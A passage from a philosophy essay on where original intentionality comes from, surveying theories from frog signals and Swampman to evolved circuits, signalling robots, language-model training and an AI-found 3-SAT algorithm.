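A community of this kind seems to need members who can already think. Hutto and Satne, quoted by Veit, set out the problem in three steps: taking part in social practices requires intelligence, intelligence requires intentionality, and intentionality requires content. If all three are true, content came before the practices that were supposed to create it. For example, a child learning the word "dog" has to notice which thing the adults are talking about. Chisholm, in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, similarly asked whether the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses, or whether people can think about horses only because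 they have words that refer to them. Van Hateren (2020), in *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality*, says that social theories such as Brandom's tacitly rely on simpler forms of intentionality.

One reply is that conventions can arise among creatures without thoughts. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms studied how this could work. Suppose one animal sees either a leopard or an eagle and makes one of two noises. Another hears the noise and either climbs a tree, which is the right response to a leopard, or hides under a bush, which is the right response to an eagle. When the response is right, each animal becomes more likely to repeat what it did. At first the noises are random. If the first noise happens to go with leopards and climbing a few times, both habits get stronger, and the second noise comes to go with eagles and hiding, though the opposite pairing would have worked just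 as well.

This shows that a shared code needs no prior agreement, but it doesn't quite save Haugeland's view. If the leopard noise is about leopards, then aboutness exists among animals that have no norms and don't correct each other. If it isn't, because being useless doesn't make a noise false, then we still need to know what turns a useful habit into a rule that someone can break.

### Directedness without content

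Hutto and Satne deny the last of their own three steps. In their view, a frog is directed at flies because natural selection shaped its response to them, but it doesn't represent flies as being any particular way. They call this *Ur-intentionality* and hold that content appears only when people take part in shared practices. The frog's response lacks content, according to Marc Slors's *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, because the frog has no other concepts to contrast with "food", and because feeding itself successfully isn't the same as getting something right. Hutto and Satne can therefore accept Burge's distinction between practical success and accuracy. They also don't have to choose between "fly" and "food" as the content of the frog's signal, since they hold that it has none.

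Rosenberg doubts that anything lies between ordinary biology and full aboutness. If responding selectively were enough for an intermediate kind, sea slugs and the Venus flytrap would have it. He thinks we start to speak of content only when a creature can be fooled, and a sunflower that follows the light never is. Hutto and Satne therefore need a kind of error that doesn't involve anything false. Rosenberg treats this as hopeless, but a frog that swallows a lead pellet does seem to fail at something, just as a heart does when it stops. Hearts aren't about anything, though, so if the frog's failure is of the same sort, it is unclear why its directedness counts as a kind of aboutness. If it doesn't, the first aboutness appeared with human culture, and Hutto and Satne's theory leaves out as many creatures as Haugeland's does.

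Slors wants to combine this theory with Dennett's. Critics have long suspected that for Dennett beliefs exist only in an observer's interpretation. Slors answers with a phrase from the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who says that an organism is "set up to be set off" by certain things. Evolution sets up a frog to be set off by flies. People also set up one another, so that a child learns to respond to handshakes, traffic lights and words. Slors argues that the same mechanism operates in all these cases. When we say that someone believes there is food on the plate, we are describing the very complicated way in which that person is set up. The description depends on us, but it refers to a responsiveness that the person has whether or not we describe it.

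Slors argues that Dennett can accept this, even though Ur-intentionality looks like the original intentionality he rejects. On Slors's reading, Dennett was rejecting the idea that *beliefs* exist independently of anyone's ascribing them, and Ur-intentionality is more basic than belief. Slors also cites a 2006 passage in which Dennett says that animals learned to distinguish the movements of other animals from the rustling of leaves, and only later to predict what those animals would do. The remaining disagreement is over the intentional stance, which Dennett thinks some animals take and Slors regards as part of a human language game.

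The proposal improves Dennett's theory by giving interpreters something to be right about. But the frog's directedness did not have to come from anything with aboutness, so if directedness counts as aboutness, it is original in the sense that matters to the regress. Slors also has difficulty explaining the first interpreters. If beliefs depend on ascription, someone must have been able to ascribe beliefs before anyone had them. He refers to a story by Wilfrid Sellars in which people who have talked only about behaviour begin to explain it by inner thoughts. Those people already speak a language about public objects, so the story begins after aboutness first appeared.

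### Living cells

In 2008, the biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch proposed a much smaller source of intentionality, the individual cell. When someone cuts a finger, the cells around the wound rearrange themselves to close a gap that wasn't planned for. An amoeba likewise adjusts to new surroundings. Fitch calls this flexible responsiveness "nano-intentionality" and thinks that no existing machine has it. In his view, nerve cells have it too, and they produce thought when they form a brain that can model several options and reject some of them. Sims also sees intentionality as a continuum from the simplest organisms to human beings.

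Fitch presents this as a defence of intrinsic intentionality, but it is hard to show that a thought has intrinsic intentionality because the thinker's cells do. If a neuron is directed at anything, it is directed at its own surroundings, not at Paris. A thought is presumably about Paris because of the way many neurons connect with one another and with the world, and that explanation would work just as well if the single neurons were about nothing. The neurons' aboutness may still help to make the thought about Paris, but then, by Oreffo's definition, the thought's intentionality would be derived from the thinker's own cells. Dennett, whose view Fitch had set out to refute, replied that the two of them agreed, which is less surprising on this reading.

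Flexible response also doesn't explain error. Sand flows into a new shape when someone digs a hole in it, but we don't say that it was trying to fill the hole. Cells differ from sand because their responses keep the organism alive, but that explanation relies again on biological function, which leaves questions about content unsettled. Fitch's boundary is also odd, because he includes amoebas, and so presumably mushrooms and oak trees, but is willing to exclude bacteria, which also respond to their surroundings.

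van Hateren describes a more specific process that might do the job. He supposes that each organism contains a mechanism that estimates its own chances of surviving and reproducing. When the estimate is low, the organism makes random changes to itself at a faster rate. When it is high, the changes slow down. The organism then tends to stay in the forms that it estimates to be good. Woodlice find damp places in a similar way, because they hurry when the ground is dry and dawdle when it is wet. An estimate can be too high or too low, which allows for error, and parts of the mechanism can stand for things that affect the organism's chances, such as predators.

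This proposal is clearer than Fitch's, but van Hateren acknowledges having no independent evidence that the mechanism exists. The proposal also raises a familiar question about the mechanism's content. If well-fed animals nearly always have good chances of survival, the mechanism might be estimating food reserves rather than chances of survival, and it would then be wrong in different cases.

### Swampman

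Philosophers call Davidson's chance duplicate of a living person *Swampman*. The proposals disagree about whether it can think when it first opens its eyes:

| Source of aboutness | What a creature needs | Does Swampman have it at first? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain biology (Searle) | The brain's causal powers | Yes |
| Experience (Kriegel, Mendelovici, Bourget) | Consciousness | Yes, if its brain makes it conscious |
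| Cells (Fitch) | Flexible living cells | Yes |
| Fitness estimates (van Hateren) | A working estimator | Yes |
| Community (Haugeland, Brandom) | A place in shared practices | No, though it might soon get one |
| Directedness (Hutto and Satne) | A history of selection or learning | No |
| Biological function (Millikan) | A history of selection | No |

A stomach that formed by chance would start digesting as soon as it had food, but a perfect copy of a banknote that formed by chance would not be money, because it didn't come from the bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses counterfeit money to explain Dretske's view that states without the right history only look like thoughts. Most people feel that thinking is more like digesting. Money depends on what people agree to accept, and it is odd to suppose that Swampman's thoughts depend on anything like that.

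Even so, views that don't require a past for thinking in general may still require one for thinking about particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two women, Alice and Twin Alice, who live on matching planets and have exactly the same experiences. Each has a brother called Bob. When Alice thinks "Bob is happy", her thought is about her own brother, not Twin Alice's, and nothing in her experience accounts for the difference. Similarly, a defender of phenomenal intentionality can say that Swampman thinks of a brother with a certain face and name, but deny that it thinks of the original person's brother, because Swampman has never met him.

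Dennett and Millikan both answered in 1996 that their theories don't have to deal with such a case. Dennett wrote that if a cow gave birth to something that matched a shark atom for atom, a biologist would treat the question of whether it was a shark as a laboured joke. Real sharks have both the ancestry and the anatomy, so biologists never have to choose between the two. Millikan said she was explaining what thoughts are, not analysing the everyday concept. Chemists explain what water is in the same way, and they don't worry that something might look like water without being H₂O.

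The reply is a fair answer to anyone who treats our reaction to Swampman as a decisive refutation. But we often find out which of two features matters by imagining a case that has only one of them. Sober did this with the toy sieve when he asked what would happen to a round green marble, and Millikan needs such comparisons to say what selection favoured a trait for. Dennett has another reason to avoid the question, which is that his two ways of explaining minds give different answers. We could predict Swampman's behaviour from the intentional stance as well as anybody's, but natural selection never designed it for anything. Millikan and Dennett would do better to discuss real creatures with new traits, such as the first frog whose eye responded to specks. Our intuitions about that frog are much weaker, which suggests that Swampman seems to think mainly because it looks and talks like one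 of us.

### Rejecting the problem

All these proposals accept that some things are about others, but Rosenberg denies it. A red octagon means "stop" because people interpret it that way. Suppose a brain circuit stores the information that Paris is the capital of France. If it is about Paris because a second circuit interprets it, the second circuit must be about both the first one and Paris, and we need a third circuit to explain that. If nothing interprets it, Rosenberg thinks that only natural selection and similar processes could give it content. But because of the disjunction problem, these processes never settle whether a thought means "crow" or "crow or currawong" (a similar Australian bird). He concludes that nothing in the brain has content, and therefore that nothing else does either.

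Rosenberg's view avoids the regress by denying that anything has intentionality. It goes further than the better-known view of Paul and Patricia Churchland. Veit, who sympathises with Rosenberg, explains that the Churchlands deny that people have beliefs but could still allow that a community's sentences have content.

Neither half of Rosenberg's argument is convincing. A shopper's memory of milk can guide her to the dairy shelf without a second circuit that reads it, so aboutness may not need a reader. A thought can also have content without having one exact content. No fact settles exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but "bald" still describes some men and not others. Likewise, even if no fact settles whether a thought's content is "crow" or "crow or currawong", the thought still isn't about tractors.

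Rosenberg also faces what he calls "one very large problem". If nothing has content, the sentence "Nothing has content" has none either, so it can't be true. He believes he can solve this but says it would take "another few pages". His explanation of why we believe in content has a similar flaw. He calls it an illusion that helped our ancestors predict one another and hunt together, but in an illusion, things normally seem to be some way that they aren't. Veit suggests that neuroscientists can go on speaking of representations in a looser sense, based on correlation or similarity, which may be all they need. But if a rat's brain contains something like a map, and the rat gets lost when the map is out of date, that seems to be most of what people meant by aboutness.

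David Cole's *Against Derived Intentionality* groups beliefs, sentences, paintings, photographs and signs together as things that all have content. His encyclopedia entry on the Chinese Room sets out an argument that aboutness doesn't depend on interpretation. A photograph of Alan Turing is of Turing, even if a viewer takes him for another man. The viewer's interpretation is only a theory about what the photograph shows, and it can be wrong. If this were true of everything with content, nothing would have to get its aboutness from something else, and there would be no chain.

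The argument works for photographs because light from Turing's face produced the image. It works less well for the name "Turing" in the caption. One reader can misunderstand the name, but if all English speakers had always used it for somebody else, it would have been that person's name. Photographs also fail the test of being able to misrepresent. A camera pointed at an actor dressed as Turing takes a good picture of the actor, which misleads people only when someone prints it in a biography of Turing. Footprints and fossils have the same kind of causal connection to the animals that left them. If that connection is enough for aboutness, aboutness is nearly everywhere and could exist before there were minds. If it isn't enough, the picture in the biography misrepresents Turing only because of what the publisher and readers take it to show, so its intentionality is still derived.

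## Applying the same tests to machines

Many people who think natural selection could give rise to original intentionality deny that a machine could have it. They usually argue either that machines only run algorithms or that people designed them. If Dennett is right that evolution is a mindless algorithm, the first reason counts against evolution too, but the second does not, because nobody designed living things.

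### What the comparison with evolution proves

Someone who wants to treat machines and evolution alike can argue as follows:

1. Natural selection is a mindless, algorithmic process.
2. Natural selection is a source of original intentionality.
3. So a mindless, algorithmic process can be a source of original intentionality.
4. So the fact that a computer only runs algorithms does not prevent it from being a source too.

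The argument works only if "source" means the same thing throughout. Dennett holds that selection itself has intentionality, so the conclusion is that a computer could have it too. But selection may have produced creatures with intentionality without having any itself, as a watch factory makes watches without telling the time. In that case, the conclusion is only that a mindless process in a computer could produce something with intentionality.

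This weaker conclusion is still enough to answer the claim that mindless steps can never lead to intentionality. It doesn't answer Searle, who agrees that evolution is mindless and attributes intentionality to the brains it produced.

In 1985 Dretske made a more specific complaint about computers, that they manipulate symbols without access to what the symbols stand for, so the meanings make no difference to what the machines do. A payroll program, for example, adds 400 and 250 in the same way whether the numbers stand for pounds or kilograms. Dennett replied that Dretske had confused whether a symbol means something to a system with whether the system can know that it does. When a young cuckoo pushes eggs out of the nest, for instance, the behavior has a point for the cuckoo, even though the cuckoo doesn't know what that point is.

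That distinction is sound, but Dretske's complaint still applies to the payroll program, which works equally well whatever the numbers stand for. It doesn't apply to a robot that reads its own battery level, because the robot will stop in the middle of a corridor if the reading is wrong. Yet both run algorithms.

### What a designer's plan settles

The objection that people designed machines needs a separate test. Sometimes a designer's plan does settle what a machine's states mean. In 1968 Terry Winograd developed SHRDLU, a program that obeyed typed commands about simulated blocks, cones and balls. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that SHRDLU's code specified which simulated features "red" and "block" corresponded to, and included a rule that two blocks can't be in the same place. One of the program's symbols stands for a block because a programmer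 decided it should.

Engineers who train a neural network choose the examples and a rule for adjusting the connections, but they don't usually decide what each internal state will stand for. They often have to run experiments afterwards to find out. Engineers can give a machine the purpose of sorting letters by postcode without planning a state that responds to the loop in a 6.

Nanay points out that a programmer has a plan before the program exists, while natural selection never has one. The usual defence of thinking machines is to deny that their intentionality is derived. Nanay wrote in 2006 that this defence was becoming more promising because some systems acquired impressive abilities without built-in routines. This limits his point about plans, because a plan can explain the content of a state only if it specifies something about that content, and a plan for a system that learns may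 specify very little.

Shepherds bred sheepdogs for herding, but nobody thinks that a sheepdog's perception of a straying ewe is about the ewe only because shepherds had thoughts about sheep. So selection by people with a purpose doesn't take away an animal's own aboutness. The example can't show that such selection could create aboutness from nothing, because the dogs' wild ancestors could already see sheep.

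Another proposed difference is that an organism's states help keep it alive. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that functions can explain content only for creatures like frogs, for whom "getting things wrong risks death". But a candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, and it isn't about anything. A patient kept alive by a ventilator can think about Paris, although the thought doesn't help the patient survive. Engineers can also build a robot that keeps its own battery charged. Self-maintenance may explain why errors matter more to animals than to most machines, but it doesn't neatly separate things with aboutness from things without it, or living things from artifacts.

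### Learning after the factory

Dretske thought that learning could make the difference. He began with a doorbell, whose ring normally indicates that someone is pressing the button. When a short circuit rings the bell, the ring doesn't indicate this, but it is still supposed to. The people who installed the bell gave it that job, so Dretske considered its meaning "tainted" by their purposes. He wanted to find states that were supposed to indicate something even though no one had assigned them that job.

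Suppose a warehouse robot has a light sensor for reading labels. The robot sometimes slips on wet floors, and each slip makes it less likely to repeat what it was doing. After a few weeks, it slows down whenever the sensor picks up strong glare, though no engineer intended this. The glare signal came to trigger this response because glare was often from wet floors, where slowing down prevented slips.

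When Dennett asked him about the robot that protects a sleeping passenger, Dretske conceded that such an artifact could acquire original intentionality. He denied only that it could have any at the moment of its creation, when its engineers would have assigned all its functions.

Fodor objected that Dretske's account needs a moment when the learning period ends. As Dennett reports, Fodor asked whether a whistle blows to tell the learner that practice is over. Until then, the state is still getting its meaning, so it can't be wrong. Suppose the robot meets glare 200 times, 190 from wet floors and ten from dry, polished ones. If the polished floors come after the learning period, the robot makes ten mistakes. If they come during it, the signal means "wet or polished" and is never wrong.

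The objection is strong if a state's meaning depends on everything that triggered it during learning, but much weaker if meaning depends on what the feedback rewarded. Slowing down prevented slips on the wet floors and achieved nothing on the polished ones. On the second view, the signal can therefore be about wet floors as soon as the robot starts to rely on it, and it can be wrong about polished floors while the robot is still learning. This means nobody has to specify when learning ends. We may still be unable to say whether the signal means "wet" or "slippery", but we have the same problem with the frog's signal for food.

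Fodor also pointed out that Dretske's account leaves out everything innate. Dretske accepted this and said he didn't think there were any innate concepts or beliefs. Dennett replied that if learning can give a state its meaning during one animal's life, natural selection can do the same over the life of a species, because it also works by trial and error. He added that natural selection, like learning, has no definite end, so the meaning of an innate state can change when the environment does.

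Dennett offered this reply in support of his view that all our intentionality is derived, but it is more useful to a defender of machine intentionality. Suppose the warehouse copies the trained robot's settings into 1,000 new robots, and each slows down for glare on its first day. Dretske has to say that their signals have no original aboutness yet, although the new robots behave exactly like the one that learned. On Dennett's reasoning, the new robots could inherit the signal's function along with the settings, as a cuckoo inherits its habits from its ancestors.

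The engineers still made one contribution, the decision to count slips as failures. Experiments with artificial evolution help show how much that decision matters.

### Evolved circuits and robots

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, published an experiment with a chip whose cells a computer could rewire. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He used 100 cells and no clock, although engineers would normally include one for such a task. A string of 1,800 bits specified the wiring, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible settings. The computer began with 50 random strings, tested each on the real chip, and bred new strings from the best performers.

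After about 5,000 generations, the chip distinguished the tones almost perfectly. Fewer than half of the cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output and apparently affected it through the physical properties of the chip. The circuit worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

Thompson's wishes explain what the output was for, but they explain less about the voltages inside the circuit. If a computer fault had produced the scoring rule instead of Thompson, the computer would still have copied the same circuits for the same reasons, and their internal states would have done the same jobs. So although Thompson's thoughts caused the selection, it was the selection that gave those states their functions. By contrast, a fuel gauge that came together by accident would have no history of success, so only somebody's purposes could make it a fault to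 read "empty" on a full tank.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an even less predictable result in 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, from ten transistors. One circuit that scored well used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, then amplified them instead of generating its own wave. Bird and Layzell had not set out to evolve a radio, but parts of the circuit acquired the function of receiving signals because circuits that received them got higher scores.

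Both experiments show that artificial selection can produce functions no person had in mind, but neither clearly produced aboutness. The evolved radio amplified whatever signals it received and didn't use them as information about anything else. It could malfunction, as a heart can, but it couldn't misrepresent anything.

Evolved signals come closer to passing these tests. In 2007 Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri, Laurent Keller and a colleague described colonies of ten robots that evolved for 500 generations, mostly in simulation. Each robot gained points near an object called "food" and lost them near one called "poison". The two objects looked the same from a distance. The robots could also give off and detect blue light, which at first had no connection with either object.

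When the robots in a colony were closely related, or the computer selected whole colonies, useful signals evolved. In some runs, the robots lit up near food and others joined them. In other runs, they lit up near poison and others stayed away. The experimenters' purposes and scoring rule were the same in every run, so they can't explain why the light went with food in one colony and with poison in another. That depended on how the robots' habits of signalling and responding developed together. If the light means anything, the colony's history determined what it means.

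In a further study in 2009, Mitri, Floreano and Keller made the robots compete for places around the food. Robots that lit up there attracted rivals, and over the generations the robots came to give off less light near food. This shows that a signal can be useful to a receiver without being useful to its sender, even when the same programmers set up both sender and receiver. It doesn't show that the robots intended to deceive.

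People still chose the goal in all these experiments. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran a simulation without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random strings, each 64 bytes long. The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. It did not score or select the strings. In about 40 per cent of runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds.

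The researchers did write the programming language, and it included instructions for copying, but physics and chemistry also made some kinds of copying possible before there was life. The programs are a counterexample to the claim that everything in a computer has the purpose a programmer gave it. Since they had no more aboutness than the first molecules that copied themselves, they aren't an example of original intentionality in a machine. But if descendants of such programs evolved states that tracked their surroundings and guided what they did, anyone who explains a frog's aboutness by selection would have to explain theirs the same way.

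### What training a language model selects for

A large language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous amount of text. In pre-training, it repeatedly predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the right token more likely. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares this with natural selection, and proposes that a pattern of these numbers has the function of doing whatever it did that helped reduce the model's errors.

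Training normally adjusts a single network, so it is closer to learning than to evolution, which acts on a population whose members leave different numbers of offspring. This difference matters little if feedback from learning can also give states their functions, as the philosopher Nicholas Shea holds. It matters more which successes the feedback rewarded.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the relevant sentences in the training text name Canberra as the capital of Australia, and 20 per cent wrongly name Sydney. Let *q* be the probability that a model gives to "Canberra", and suppose that it gives the rest to "Sydney". Pre-training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. Its average penalty is therefore

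−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *q* is 0.8. That penalty is about 0.50. A model that was 99 per cent confident in the correct answer would have a penalty of about 0.93. In this example, pre-training favours the model that matches the text over the one that is more accurate about Australia.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes the same point with an example in which the facts change. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard about it yet. "Warsaw" is now a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write. Pre-training changes the model according to the probability of the words, whether or not they are true.

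Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pre-training can sometimes do more. Because there are many more ways to describe situations than there are situations, a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found internal states that matched the positions of the pieces. When they altered a state to match a board where one of the opponent's pieces had become the player's own, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board.

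This is good evidence that the network uses those states to keep track of something. But in Othello, the moves so far determine the position of the pieces, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a pattern in the list of moves. We can't tell from this example which of the two the state is about. Facts about Poland are different, because no pattern in old text guarantees that Warsaw is still the capital.

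Experiments on language models have found similar structure. In one, researchers identified an operation that a model used to get from a country to its capital. Applying this operation while the model was processing "China" tended to make it produce "Beijing". The method had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The successful cases show that the relation between the model's states affected its answer, but not whether this relation corresponds to the one between countries and capitals or to the way people write about them.

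### Selection by human approval

Most chatbots go through a further stage of training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developers then adjust the chatbot to get higher scores from that network. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives some of the model's states the function of tracking facts, because people are asked to prefer true answers. On this view, a false answer fails the standard that shaped the model, even if it is a likely sequence of words.

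Cojocariu replies that the raters supply this connection with the world. They compare an answer with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a score. The frog needs no intermediary, because a fly feeds it regardless of what anyone believes about flies.

Sober's test for "selection for" supports part of this reply. If the raters had all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would have rewarded "Sydney". So their approval affected the training directly, and the truth affected it only through their beliefs. But the truth was still a cause, because if Canberra hadn't been the capital, the raters wouldn't have believed it was and wouldn't have rewarded "Canberra". As with the frog, there are several causes in the history, and a theory of content has to specify which of them determines content.

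The reply applies less well to training that rewards actual results rather than people's judgments of them. A developer can reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests, and whether it passes doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point to newer models that control robots and are trained on a combination of images, language, the positions of the robot's joints and records of its movements. Some internal states survive the training because they help the robot change its surroundings in the right way. People still choose the tasks, as they did in Thompson's experiment, but the robot's effects on its surroundings don't depend on whether a rater notices them.

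Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a camera or a robot body is enough, since a model could learn only patterns in the pixels. They also suggest that a model's states might divide up the world in ways that match no human concept. If so, the states can't have copied their contents one by one from human thoughts, but it would also be harder for us to say what the states are about.

### Swamp models

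A history of training matters only if a machine without one would lack aboutness. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained language model. It would answer every question as the trained model does. They hold that its states would be about nothing, because it has no history that makes some of its answers successes and others failures.

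They add that even brief training would start to give the network's states content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes Shea's similar view that Swampman lacks settled content at first but can acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. This is less counterintuitive than saying that Swampman must wait thousands of generations, but it raises a version of Fodor's question again. If a network already gives perfect answers, training has nothing to correct and might leave its weights exactly as they were, and it is hard to believe that merely checking its answers would make its states about Poland.

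*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different doubt about the appeal to selection. Selection can settle what a state represents once some other part of the system uses it in the right way. The theory therefore assumes a system already organised to use content, but we wanted to explain how such systems arise. This circularity would be serious if "use" meant "understand", but use can be mechanical. A frog's brain uses a signal from the eye when the signal makes the tongue move, and later layers of a network use earlier ones in a similar way. We still have to say which mechanical uses are enough for aboutness, and that is as difficult for frogs as for networks.

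### Content that comes from human text

Even if a model's states have content, that content may be derived. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways on separate islands. It knows no English, but it learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers them itself. Its messages about coconuts might look sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut, and any meaning the messages have seems to come from the castaways.

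Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that people rely on one another in much the same way. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in this chain, with states that can be about uranium whether or not anyone is interpreting them at the time.

They call this "intrinsic meaning", but they use the phrase for meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter. They say the question is whether a model's states have such meaning, not how the states came to have it. Anyone interested in the regress must also ask how. If people's thoughts about uranium help make the model's states about uranium, then by Oreffo's definition those states have derived intentionality. So do the thoughts of most people who have only read about uranium. The model's states could therefore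 have real content and owe it to people, as a reader's thoughts do.

A person who learns about uranium from a book can already see, touch and remember other things, and can connect the new word with them. A model trained only on text, however, may depend on other people for all its contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from living things.

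Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers soon form new associations with words such as "heavy" and "outside", because gravity is weaker and going outside without a suit would kill them. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and won't change until it learns from text the settlers have written. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track text about a world and not the world itself.

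The example shows that the model is out of date, but a grandmother on Earth might give the same advice in a letter. We would say that she was wrong about Mars, not that she was thinking about text. The advice is dangerous only if "outside" refers to the place beyond the airlock. Cojocariu can answer that it does so for the settlers who read the advice, but not for the model. To decide between these views, we need to know how the model uses the word. If someone tells the model that it is on Mars and its output then includes a warning to the settlers to put on suits, it is doing more than repeating what people on Earth usually say about fresh air.

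*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns against assuming that a model must either manipulate empty forms or understand as a human being does. The first view ignores the internal organisation that the model acquires by learning from human language. That seems right, but a rich organisation is compatible with both original and derived content, so it doesn't show where the content came from.

A further question is whether a model's sentences mean anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a sentence means something only if the right intentions lie behind it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen had suggested that an unspoken intention to speak the community's language might be enough. The paper replies that speakers often need more specific intentions, for example to resolve an ambiguity. If a person writes "I'll meet you at the bank", her intention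 determines whether "bank" means a riverbank or a place that lends money.

A model may also contain something that settles which sense of "bank" is meant. If one internal state leads it to continue with fishing and another leads it to continue with loans, the difference between those states helps fix the meaning, as a speaker's intention would. Critics can insist that intentions require more, such as a wish to communicate. The model's sentences would then have only the meaning that English speakers give them, like a sentence written in sand by the wind. But its internal states could still be about things, because a frog's signal is about something without any intention behind it.

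### A discovery in borrowed words

In 3-SAT, a formula contains many clauses, each of which joins three statements with "or". The task is to find out whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes every clause true. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, choices. Under a well-known conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 AI systems at two companies refuted it. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's refutation, which came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted its refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

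The model's vocabulary was certainly second-hand, since people invented the words "clause" and "variable" and gave them their meanings. But no person had previously thought that this particular procedure solves 3-SAT so quickly, so the model can't have inherited that thought. By Haugeland's standard, the thought isn't derived, because derived content has to come from something with the same content. By Oreffo's broader definition, it is at least partly derived if human usage helps determine what the model's states are about. The same would be true of a student who learned the words from a textbook and then discovered the algorithm, but nobody would call her discovery second-hand for that reason.

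Novelty isn't enough for thought, however. A pocket calculator can show that 7,418 × 9,263 is 68,712,934, which perhaps nobody had worked out before, but we don't credit the calculator with a thought about it. Its makers knew a method that works for any multiplication and built the calculator to follow it. Nobody knew the method for 3-SAT, so the plans of the model's makers can't explain why it arrived at a correct algorithm instead of one of the countless incorrect ones. A better explanation is that some of the model's internal states kept track of formulas and of what follows from them.

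The model found an algorithm that someone merely continuing the existing literature would have said did not exist, because researchers had published many results that assumed the hypothesis was true. This counts against the suspicion that the model tracks only the way people write about formulas. That suspicion was reasonable about Warsaw, where the model might not have detected a difference between the likely words and the true ones.

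Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a 3-SAT formula is itself a string of symbols, so a model can work on it directly. A model that has learned only from text can't work on rain directly, so if it has states about rain, they still depend on people who have experienced rain.
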